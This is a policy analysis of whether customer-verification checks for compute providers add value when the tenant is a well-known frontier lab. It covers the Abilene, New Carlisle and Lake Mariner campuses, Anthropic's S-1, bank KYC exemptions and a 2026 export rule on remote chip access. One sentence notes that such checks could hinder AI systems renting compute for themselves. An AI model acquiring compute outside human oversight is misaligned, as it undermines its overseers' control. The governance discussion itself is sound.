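# What customer verification adds when the cloud tenant is an already-known frontier lab

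## Campuses built for one lab, and the case for checking cloud customers

Customer verification means finding out who a customer is before selling to them, and monitoring the account afterwards. Banks have done this for decades under the name "know your customer" (KYC). Since 2023, several researchers and at least one large technology company have argued that businesses renting out computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence should do it too. A company that supplies compute to others is a compute provider, whether or not it calls itself a cloud. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

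The proposals assumed that a provider has many customers, some of them strangers. But much of today's largest capacity is in single-tenant campuses, which are data-center sites, or separate parts of them, whose AI chips all serve one customer. That customer is often a well-known lab. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, ranks the known AI data centers by the electrical power available to their computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis ranks first, followed by a site in Indiana where Amazon's chips serve Anthropic and a site in Texas where Oracle's chips serve OpenAI.

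### The parties at a large AI site

Such a site involves four roles, and one company can hold several of them. A landowner or developer secures the land and power supply and puts up the buildings. An owner buys the chips. An operator runs the site. The lab uses the chips for training (making or improving a model) or for inference (running a finished model for its users).

Financing is a large part of why another company often leases the data center that a lab uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers and found that it would pay a heavy premium to borrow for them. Lenders offered materially better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. A customer-verification rule would naturally fall on the company that signs.

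### Three campuses and who holds which role

At the Abilene, Texas, campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry dated November 1, 2026. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Based on satellite images, permits and company statements, Epoch AI puts the site at 824 megawatts and the equivalent of about a million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used to compare AI hardware). Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two are running, based on how long the earlier ones took.

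Other companies own the buildings. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* cites a Financial Times report that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data-center company Crusoe owned the facility before it opened. The directory Data Center Map names Crusoe as the operator and lists the campus under the energy company Lancium. It is less clear who owns the land. Converge Digest lists Lancium, Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure among the partners and developers without specifying each firm's role.

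Whether the Abilene campus has one tenant also depends on where its boundary is drawn. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* counts Microsoft's capacity as part of the Abilene campus, which would give it two tenants. OpenAI's eight buildings would still fit the definition of a single-tenant campus if treated as a separate part of the larger site.

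At **New Carlisle, Indiana**, Amazon builds the site, owns the chips (its own Trainium2 design) and runs the cloud service through which Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, dated October 19, 2026, estimates 1,037 megawatts and about 818,000 H100-equivalents across 18 buildings, with 14 more buildings due by early 2028. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, in which it had invested $8 billion, according to Sherwood News's summary of a New York Times report on the site.

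The Indiana buildings are part of Amazon's Project Rainier. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Rainier as one system spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that most of its chips were running inference, which matters for the proposals below because they were written mainly with training in mind.

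**Lake Mariner, New York.** Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack, a young cloud company, in data centers in Texas and New York "custom built for Anthropic". Outside trackers connect the announcement with a New York site at a former coal plant on Lake Ontario. TeraWulf develops the site and Fluidstack leases the buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, dated August 24, 2026, lists an entity called the AI XPV Platform as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the "likely" user. One building was running by then, with about 59,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected a much larger second one by the end of October.

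In June, Broadcom (2026), which co-designs Google's AI chips, set up a financing arrangement called the AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Its first $35 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic. The platform leases the chips to Anthropic (Quartz, 2026). If Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the chips does not cover the debt, Broadcom owes the holders of certain notes the rest. Google backs Fluidstack's own borrowing in a similar way, according to reporting collected by Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure. So at least two large companies have a direct financial interest in Anthropic without being its landlord or its cloud.

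Lake Mariner is the least certain of the three cases. Lockwood marks its tie to Anthropic as speculated, and the only Fluidstack project he marks as confirmed is River Bend in Louisiana, whose first hall is due in the second quarter of 2027. On July 15, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* listed the owner as Fluidstack and the users as Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. By late August, Epoch AI had changed the owner, removed G42 and the Nvidia chips, and cut its estimate of computing capacity by more than half. The newer entry probably covers a smaller part of the site, but careful outsiders still revised both the owner and the users within six weeks, even though press reports had already linked the site to a famous lab.

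The table gives each role as the latest of these records has it.

| Campus | Developer or building owner | Operator | Chip owner | Lab | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Crusoe and Blue Owl, on a Lancium campus | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI | November 1, 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | October 19, 2026 |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | Fluidstack, which leases the buildings | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) | August 24, 2026 |

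A lab that rents the building itself may have no cloud company above it. In July 2026 Anthropic leased a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, directly from TeraWulf for 20 years and $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). TeraWulf left a joint venture with Fluidstack in the same move.

### From bank law to cloud computing

The fullest early proposal for verifying compute customers was *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They modeled it on bank law. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress extended through the PATRIOT Act of 2001, requires financial institutions to identify their customers and assess the risk each one poses. They must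 also establish a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to a unit of the Treasury. The law relies on banks because money has to pass through them and they see things about their customers that the government does not.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from the banks' experience. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers broke their transactions into smaller ones, which is known as structuring. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

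Microsoft applied the idea to AI in 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, called for methods borrowed from KYC to make AI development more accountable, and Microsoft's report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* asked for a KYC program outright, as Egan and Heim record. Microsoft was then OpenAI's main compute provider, so one of the first calls for customer checks came from a company that almost certainly knew who its largest AI customer was.

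Egan and Heim's version uses a compute threshold. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into total FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip) without looking at its code or data. A customer approaching the threshold would have to undergo checks on its identity, owners and stated purpose. The provider would keep records, watch for changes in use, and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached as of 2023.

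A threshold of that kind doesn't help sort customers at a campus like Abilene. Epoch AI puts the site's peak speed at about 2 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, several times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, takes around fourteen hours. Real training runs use higher precision and run well below peak speed, so a few days is more realistic. The tenant therefore crosses the threshold soon after moving in, as everyone knew it would before the campus was built.

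### What the checks were for

Egan and Heim's proposal has three aims. The one that gets the most attention is finding developers the government does not know about. Whoever buys the most training compute is probably at the cutting edge, so the provider's records could point officials to companies they should be talking to. This aim also covers AI systems that might try to rent compute for themselves, which a requirement that every customer be a real legal entity would hinder. But the government already knew about OpenAI and Anthropic. Egan and Heim list both among the companies that had already made public safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

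Customer checks are also meant to keep barred users out. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but in 2023 Chinese firms could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies were not required to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They preferred checks combined with a narrower rule against selling large amounts of compute to organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled goods. Unlike an exported chip, cloud access can be withdrawn by the provider at any time.

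The remaining aim is to give the government a point at which it can apply later rules. If Congress made safe-development practices or cybersecurity standards mandatory, a provider could ask for proof of compliance before switching on the chips. This aim doesn't depend on the customer being unknown, so it carries over most easily to a famous lab. But the government would have to write such rules first, and the proposal would have to cover the compute in question. Egan and Heim left inference largely outside their scope, while Albergotti reports that most of Rainier's chips run inference.

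Customer verification also needs a provider to carry it out. Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity "providing access to computing power and infrastructure", which they expected would usually be a cloud company. At Abilene the provider is clearly Oracle, and at New Carlisle it is Amazon. At Lake Mariner it could be either Fluidstack, which leases the buildings, or a financing platform that owns the chips but has investors rather than a cloud company's engineers. Egan and Heim left room for a wider definition that includes hardware suppliers and companies running large amounts of compute in-house, and flagged the question for further research. The wider definition would probably be needed to cover a lab that rents its own campus, as in Kentucky.

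### A rule for foreign customers only

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US providers of cloud infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. For domestic customers, providers would only have had to establish that the customer and its owners were American.

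The proposed rule was based on two executive orders. One, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The other, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, was the basis for the part about training large models. President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. No final rule is known to have followed, and the proposal has no legal force without one.

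OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and all three campuses are in the United States. Even if the Commerce Department finished the rule as drafted, Oracle would have to tell it little more about OpenAI than that the company is not foreign. Requiring full verification of a US lab at a US site would extend the rule, and anyone proposing that would have to explain its purpose. At Abilene and New Carlisle, at least, the purpose cannot be to identify the developer, because the trade press did that while the buildings were still under construction.

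## What a customer check asks, and which answers are already public

A customer check covers much more than the developer's name. Egan and Heim drew up a full list of possible requirements as a starting point for talks with the industry. A provider would first collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors, senior managers, governing documents and tax number. It would then identify key staff and beneficial owners, including their aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers, and check all of this against official registries.

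The remaining items on the list add detail to the duties concerning purpose, monitoring, reporting and records. The customer would give details of anyone it sublets to, where relevant. The provider would share information with other providers to catch customers who split their orders between them, and would confirm that the customer follows any rules the government attaches to compute.

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies that published little of the information needed for a customer check. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but OpenAI has not.

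### What Anthropic disclosed in order to sell shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Investors can sue over serious errors in the filing, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day.

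The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) answers most of the company questions in a customer check. It gives the exact legal name (Anthropic, PBC), the legal form (a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose), the federal tax number and an address. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) notes that the address is a mail drop in downtown San Francisco that many startups use. A provider could therefore verify the address without learning where Anthropic works.

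Anthropic also explains who controls it. Through a jointly owned company, its seven co-founders hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. According to Mint, any four of them can decide an ordinary question. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of Reuters reporting on the filing, names the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, and several directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* even records 4.6 million shares that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can vote on behalf of charitable funds.

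The US definition of a beneficial owner, which Egan and Heim borrow, covers any individual who owns at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. No shareholder in Anthropic reaches 25 percent. Amazon holds 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, both in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would hold 23.8 percent if it exchanged all its convertible loans for shares. The beneficial owners are therefore the people with control, and identifying them takes some judgment even with the documents. The founders qualify, and the trustees arguably do, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

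Much of the rest of the filing concerns compute, Anthropic's largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on it in the first half of 2026 and named its large suppliers, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Fortune put Anthropic's future commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) at roughly $800 billion, and Mint at $900.9 billion including leases. The totals differ, probably because they include different kinds of contract, so an official who wanted one figure would still have to ask for it.

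The S-1 also omits the names of investors who held less than 5 percent and were not selling in the offering, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes. Tom's Hardware found no breakdown of computing by chip type or gigawatt, and no account of how Anthropic divides its compute between training, research and serving customers. An S-1 is meant to help investors price shares, which they can do without knowing what runs in each building.

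OpenAI has also filed for an IPO, but its filing is not public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026. SEC staff review such drafts in private, and the company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. In early December OpenAI still hoped to list the following year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, outsiders have the selected revenue and fundraising figures that Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's full accounts. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, declined to discuss the numbers in a November interview for The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market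 maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

### The list, sorted

The table sorts Egan and Heim's items by who has the answer. "Provider only" means the compute provider has the answer from its contract or billing, or could get it by asking. "No outsider" means neither the provider nor the public has a reliable answer. Banks and tax offices also hold some of these details but cannot pass them to a cloud company.

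| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and form | Public | Public |
| Tax number | Public | Provider only |
| Directors and senior managers | Public | Public |
| Who controls the company | Public | Public in outline |
| Owners and their stakes | Public for holders of 5 percent or more | Public in part |
| Key people's home addresses and ID numbers | Provider only | Provider only |
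| Purpose of the compute, company-wide | Public, as shares of spending | No outsider, apart from estimates |
| Purpose of the compute at one campus | Provider only, and roughly | Provider only, and roughly |
| Sublessors | Provider only for what the contract allows; no outsider for what happens | Same |
| Usage over time | Provider only | Provider only |
| Presence on sanctions lists or the Entity List | Public | Public |
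| Origin of logins and data traffic | Provider only | Provider only |
| Source of funds | Public for the main sources | Public in part |
| Safety and security practices | Claims public; actual practice mostly no outsider | Same |
| Records of compute supplied | Provider only | Provider only |

Nearly everything about Anthropic's identity is public, but very little is public about what it does with a particular set of chips. OpenAI's column differs mainly in the rows on ownership and money. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit foundation controlled the company and held about 26 percent of it, and that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. New investors have come in since, so an outsider can't easily tell whether either stake is still above 25 percent, but a cloud provider could ask OpenAI and get an answer within days.

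The row on key people is different because the missing facts would serve little purpose. Newspapers have already published the founders' ages and careers, as in Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Home addresses help a provider distinguish people who share a name, but a provider doesn't need one to identify Dario Amodei, and collecting the founders' addresses would create a file that someone could steal.

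A customer check also covers purpose, and the answer for one campus can be the opposite of the answer for the whole company. Tom's Hardware calculates from the S-1 that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, with the rest going to training, research and internal use. Yet Project Rainier was running mostly inference when Albergotti reported on it. Both can be right, because some sites may lean toward inference while others train, and researchers run a good deal of inference themselves. Anthropic also describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares, so the balance at one campus could shift without any change in the contract.

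Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider would struggle to verify a stated purpose. Cloud companies promise customers privacy, and some sell services that make it technically impossible for them to see customer data. Training and inference can also both use very large numbers of chips. But the provider does know what kind of chips the customer ordered, how they are connected, and the hours of use. Egan and Heim suggest starting with these details, since the typical patterns differ by purpose.

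One of their high-risk factors doesn't work for these tenants. They propose that providers report customers who request far more compute than developers typically use for the current leading models. A frontier lab commissions a campus to go beyond the current models, so every new site would trigger a report, and the official who received it would learn nothing from it. Other factors on the same list are more useful. Large flows of data to a country of concern, or logins from there, would be just as worrying at a famous lab as at an unknown one. Either could point to stolen credentials, and the provider may be the only outsider able to notice.

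### The argument that the check is redundant

Someone who thinks all this is a waste of time at Abilene or New Carlisle could argue as follows.

1. Customer checks exist to learn who the customer is.
2. At a campus built for OpenAI or Anthropic, everyone already knows who the customer is.
3. A duty that yields no information has no benefit.

It follows that a customer check at such a campus has no benefit. Since it imposes some burden, the government should not require it. The reasoning is valid, so whether the argument succeeds depends on whether its premises are true.

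Egan and Heim would reject the claim that checks exist to learn who the customer is. Finding unknown developers was only one of their scheme's three aims, and only the first few items on their list concern identity. A narrower argument against only the identity check is more convincing, but it would change much less. Oracle would not have to ask OpenAI for its certificate of incorporation, but the questions about purpose, subletting and usage would remain.

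The cloud provider certainly knows who the customer is, though others may not. Egan and Heim note in their appendix that developers request chips in advance because they are scarce, and that orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already run something like a customer check to make sure the provider gets paid. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is more than a thousand times as large as those orders, at $110 billion through April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

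Egan and Heim were addressing the worry that a provider might not know in advance which customers will cross the threshold, since a customer's total compute only becomes clear as it accumulates. They replied that providers hear about large orders early enough to carry out the check. Their argument shows that the check is practical, but the government does not learn what a provider knows unless a rule requires the provider to report it.

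Frontier labs are well known, but public knowledge of whose data centers they use is patchy. At Lake Mariner, outside trackers still call Anthropic only the likely user. Anthropic also uses SpaceX's data centers, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' SEC filings. SpaceX named Anthropic in its June prospectus but not in any filing since. In its third-quarter report, it attributed 34.5 percent of revenue to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg then identified as Anthropic. Anthropic did name SpaceX in its S-1. For several months, then, SpaceX's quarterly accounts did not name the customer in one of the largest compute contracts in the world. The public learned more because Anthropic chose to sell shares, and a lab that stays private may never disclose as much.

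A duty to check customers can be useful even if it produces no new information. If a customer signs a statement about its owners and purpose, a false statement can become an offense. If a provider must keep records, investigators can use them after an accident. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists this after-the-fact attribution among the reasons for providers to keep records. It compares compute providers with airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. Checks may also deter impostors, so an airline that finds none in a year hasn't shown that its checks are unnecessary.

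The airline comparison is limited because OpenAI has no reason to pretend to be another company, so checking its name deters almost nothing. The other benefits depend on something outside the check, such as a penalty for false statements or a safety rule that a customer has to satisfy before the chips come on. Without those, the identity items are nearly redundant at a famous lab's campus.

### How much an answer is worth

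Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference between a useful question and a formality. It counts information in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. For a question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose, for illustration, that an official is 99.9 percent sure the tenant at Abilene is OpenAI, but thinks the campus is equally likely to be used mostly for training or mostly for serving users. Checking the tenant's name would then provide H(0.999), or about 0.011 bit of information on average. Learning the campus's main use would provide 1 bit, nearly ninety times as much.

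These figures depend on the probabilities assumed beforehand. If "likely" means 90 percent at Lake Mariner, confirming Anthropic as the user is worth 0.47 bit, about forty times the value of confirming OpenAI at Abilene. An official who knew only that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending serves customers might take 27 percent as the chance that a given site mostly serves customers. The training question would then be worth 0.84 bit.

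Purpose is hard to verify, so the lab's answer may be unreliable and therefore less informative. If the lab's statement about purpose is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the truth is, the information it provides at even odds falls from 1 bit to 1 − H(0.9), or 0.53 bit. That is still much more than confirming the lab's name provides.

Bits measure how surprising an answer is, though, and leave out the stakes. Learning that the tenant is someone else, which has a 0.1 percent chance, would provide almost 10 bits, but it is so rare that it adds only 0.01 bits to the average. Its value to a government depends on what the government would do in response. If the identity check costs $20,000 in staff time, it pays for itself when the harm it would prevent in that rare case exceeds $20 million ($20,000 divided by 0.001). Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon comes to about $30 million a day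 if spread evenly over ten years. If a barred company were using a campus of that size, the damage would surely exceed $20 million.

Conversely, the training question could yield a full bit of information and still be useless, if no rule treats a training site differently from an inference site and no official would act on the answer. An answer's value depends on the decisions it would affect, and the US government has not yet made any such decisions for most items in the table.

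### How banks treat customers everyone knows

Banks have long had to decide how much to ask well-known customers. The Treasury's identification rule requires banks to collect and verify identifying details from new customers. Section 1020.100 of the Treasury's regulations defines "customer" to exclude companies listed on the main US stock exchanges. It also excludes existing account holders if the bank reasonably believes it knows their true identity.

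A separate rule, section 1010.230, requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. It exempts listed companies, their majority-owned American subsidiaries, and companies whose securities are registered with the SEC, presumably because the SEC already makes such companies disclose their large shareholders and the people in charge.

The definition of a listed company comes from section 1020.315, which excuses banks from reporting the large cash transactions of certain customers. A bank must notify the Treasury that it is treating a listed company as exempt and review the designation every year. Under the same section, the bank must still report suspicious activity. General compliance rules also require banks to understand the purpose of every customer relationship and monitor it, including those with listed companies.

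International standards are similar. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, divides customer checks in its Recommendation 10 into identifying the customer, identifying the beneficial owner, understanding the purpose of the relationship, and continuing to scrutinize the relationship. Under its guidance on the recommendation, banks need not identify the shareholders of a listed company whose disclosure rules make its ownership transparent. The guidance also lists such companies as lower-risk customers, for whom countries may allow lighter checks. Lighter checks can include less monitoring, but they are not allowed when a bank suspects a crime.

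Rules like these would apply differently to Anthropic and OpenAI. Since November 19, a bank has been able to skip the identity and ownership items for Anthropic. It could not skip the ownership items for OpenAI, which is just as famous, because OpenAI's shares are not listed. Fame matters only under the exclusion for existing customers, which depends on the bank's own belief about who the customer is. Under a similar exclusion, Oracle could probably skip the identity items when OpenAI takes its next building.

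A bank can check the owners of a listed company less closely because another regulator already makes the company publish who they are. No regulator makes a lab publish what it trains at a given site. The bank exemptions therefore support dropping only the parts of a compute check that the S-1 already covers.

### Exempting the known labs, or asking everyone

An exemption for known labs would need someone to decide which labs are known. If the government keeps a list, every lab will lobby to be on it, and an official who leaves one off in effect declares it suspect. A stock-exchange listing is a cleaner test, but it would exempt Anthropic and not OpenAI, whose campuses raise the same questions. Cloud providers could decide instead, as banks do for their existing customers, but they are hardly neutral. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and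 Google own parts of Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it.

Incumbents would gain something from any of these tests, because a newcomer that wanted a campus would go through checks that its established rivals skip, perhaps while competing with them for the same buildings. How much that matters depends on how burdensome the checks are. Heim and colleagues note that regulators in the United States and Britain were already examining the partnerships between labs and cloud companies. They expected their own measures to have a limited effect on competition, because the measures would apply only to customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If they are right, the checks would be a small burden for a newcomer and for OpenAI alike, so an exemption would save the known labs very little.

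There are reasonable objections to asking known labs the same questions as other customers. Staff who fill in forms with answers everyone knows may stop reading them, and such duties can become expensive, as they have for American banks. But banks check millions of customers, and a compute threshold would cover only a few. A stronger objection is that a uniform duty to collect founders' home addresses creates a risky store of sensitive files and adds almost no useful information.

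Requiring the same answers from every customer above the threshold, but letting providers take them from public filings where those exist, would avoid most of these problems. Someone could complete the identity items for Anthropic from its S-1 in an hour. OpenAI would have to supply its ownership details itself until it lists. Nobody would need to decide which labs are well known enough to be treated differently. Both labs would have to answer the questions about purpose, subletting and usage directly, because neither has done so publicly.

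The wording of an exemption matters as much as who qualifies for it, because labs are starting to do without cloud companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the S-1 includes plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centers. Partners would supply the land and power and run the sites day to day, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Anthropic calls the plan Anthropic Direct, and payments under its five-year leases total $125.2 billion before interest.

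Heim and colleagues warned against letting an AI company escape the rules by describing its compute as internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They counted companies that mainly supply themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers. At an Anthropic Direct site, Anthropic could say that it has no cloud provider, and its landlord could say that it only rents out a building. If the law also excused known labs from customer checks, neither company would have to tell the government anything about the site.

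## Resellers, sub-tenants and owners behind a known name

People call Abilene OpenAI's campus because OpenAI uses the chips there. The name doesn't show who signed for the chips, which companies stand between the signer and the chips' owner, who runs work on the machines, or who owns the signer. The answers are often trivial when a small business rents a few servers, but with AI chips they regularly involve several companies.

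The company that signs the contract is usually the easiest to identify, even when a supplier leaves the name out of its accounts, as SpaceX did with Anthropic. But the signer can be an intermediary. Reuters reported in June 2025 that CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in AI chips, would supply capacity to Google, which would sell it on to OpenAI. A customer check by CoreWeave would have correctly identified Google, and only Google's own check would have identified OpenAI.

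In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced a longer chain, in which the company running the work was not a party to the original sale. Aivres, an American server company, sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat. Indosat rented them to INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai that could not have bought them. The arrangement appears to have been legal at the time.

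Ownership matters slightly at New Carlisle, because Amazon, which would be checking Anthropic, is also a shareholder in it. It matters much more when a company that cannot lawfully buy chips sets up a subsidiary abroad to sign for them. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed that its chip license requirement covers such subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

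### OpenAI as a possible landlord

A sub-tenant is a party that uses compute through the customer and has no contract with the provider. OpenAI has talked about taking on sub-tenants. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that selling infrastructure could become a business later, though OpenAI was not actively pursuing it. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was looking at ways to sell compute capacity more directly to other companies and to individuals. In the same post he defended commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which suggests a motive, since a lab that has signed for more capacity than it currently needs will want someone else to pay for the surplus.

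Altman's post expresses interest and is not evidence that anyone besides OpenAI uses chips at Abilene. But if OpenAI did sublet part of the campus, Oracle would still bill one customer, and outsiders would still call it OpenAI's campus.

A lab can also let others use its chips without renting them out, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when companies pay to use their models through an API. The lab keeps more control this way, because customers send text to a model the lab chose and the lab can log the requests. A sub-tenant renting bare chips brings its own code and may train whatever it likes. Egan and Heim's item on sublessors was aimed at bare-chip rental.

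Labs already run ownership checks on their model customers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. Its cloud providers have no direct relationship with most of those customers and would have to rely on Anthropic for the results of its checks.

### The November 2026 rule

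On November 19, 2026, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect before the agency had considered public comments. It is the most detailed American attempt so far to identify who is behind a data center's customers. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

BIS wrote the rule because Chinese companies could rent the advanced chips they were barred from buying. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the text did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

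The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they are going to a data center that gives barred companies more than a set amount of compute. The barred companies are those whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data center.

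The amount is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS already used for single chips. TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operand. For Nvidia's H100, working with 16-bit numbers, that comes to

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

"Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the chips' TPP, so 758 H100s cross the threshold. National Law Review calculates that five of Nvidia's GB200 racks would also cross it. The 32 racks in Jakarta have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

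The threshold applies to the compute that barred companies receive, however large the site is. It also covers "linked data centers", which are sites connected physically or digitally to work as one pool. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by placing 400 chips for a Chinese customer in each of two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves unclear whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each count together.

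The rule also extends to customers' customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble covers a data center that serves a permitted customer who is training AI models (which the rule calls "super intelligence", or SI) for a barred company, helping to train them, or providing it with models. Under the last category, if a permitted company rents chips in Malaysia to run a chatbot and sells access to a Chinese firm, the data center's supplier may have a problem, even though the Chinese firm has no direct access to the servers. A sub-tenant can therefore bring a site within the rule either by renting bare chips or by buying the use of a model.

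### What the supplier has to find out

BIS leaves most of the investigating to the companies that sell the chips. For example, under Note 3 to the new section, a server maker that wants to ship to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, has to obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether persons in the barred countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. Control is a wider test than the location of the parent's headquarters, and in the preamble BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

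If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier has a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a barred use and therefore needs a license. Ordinarily, a provider that never asks about sub-tenants can honestly say it doesn't know of any, but under the new rule, a supplier that gets no answer is in nearly the same position as one that learns of a barred use.

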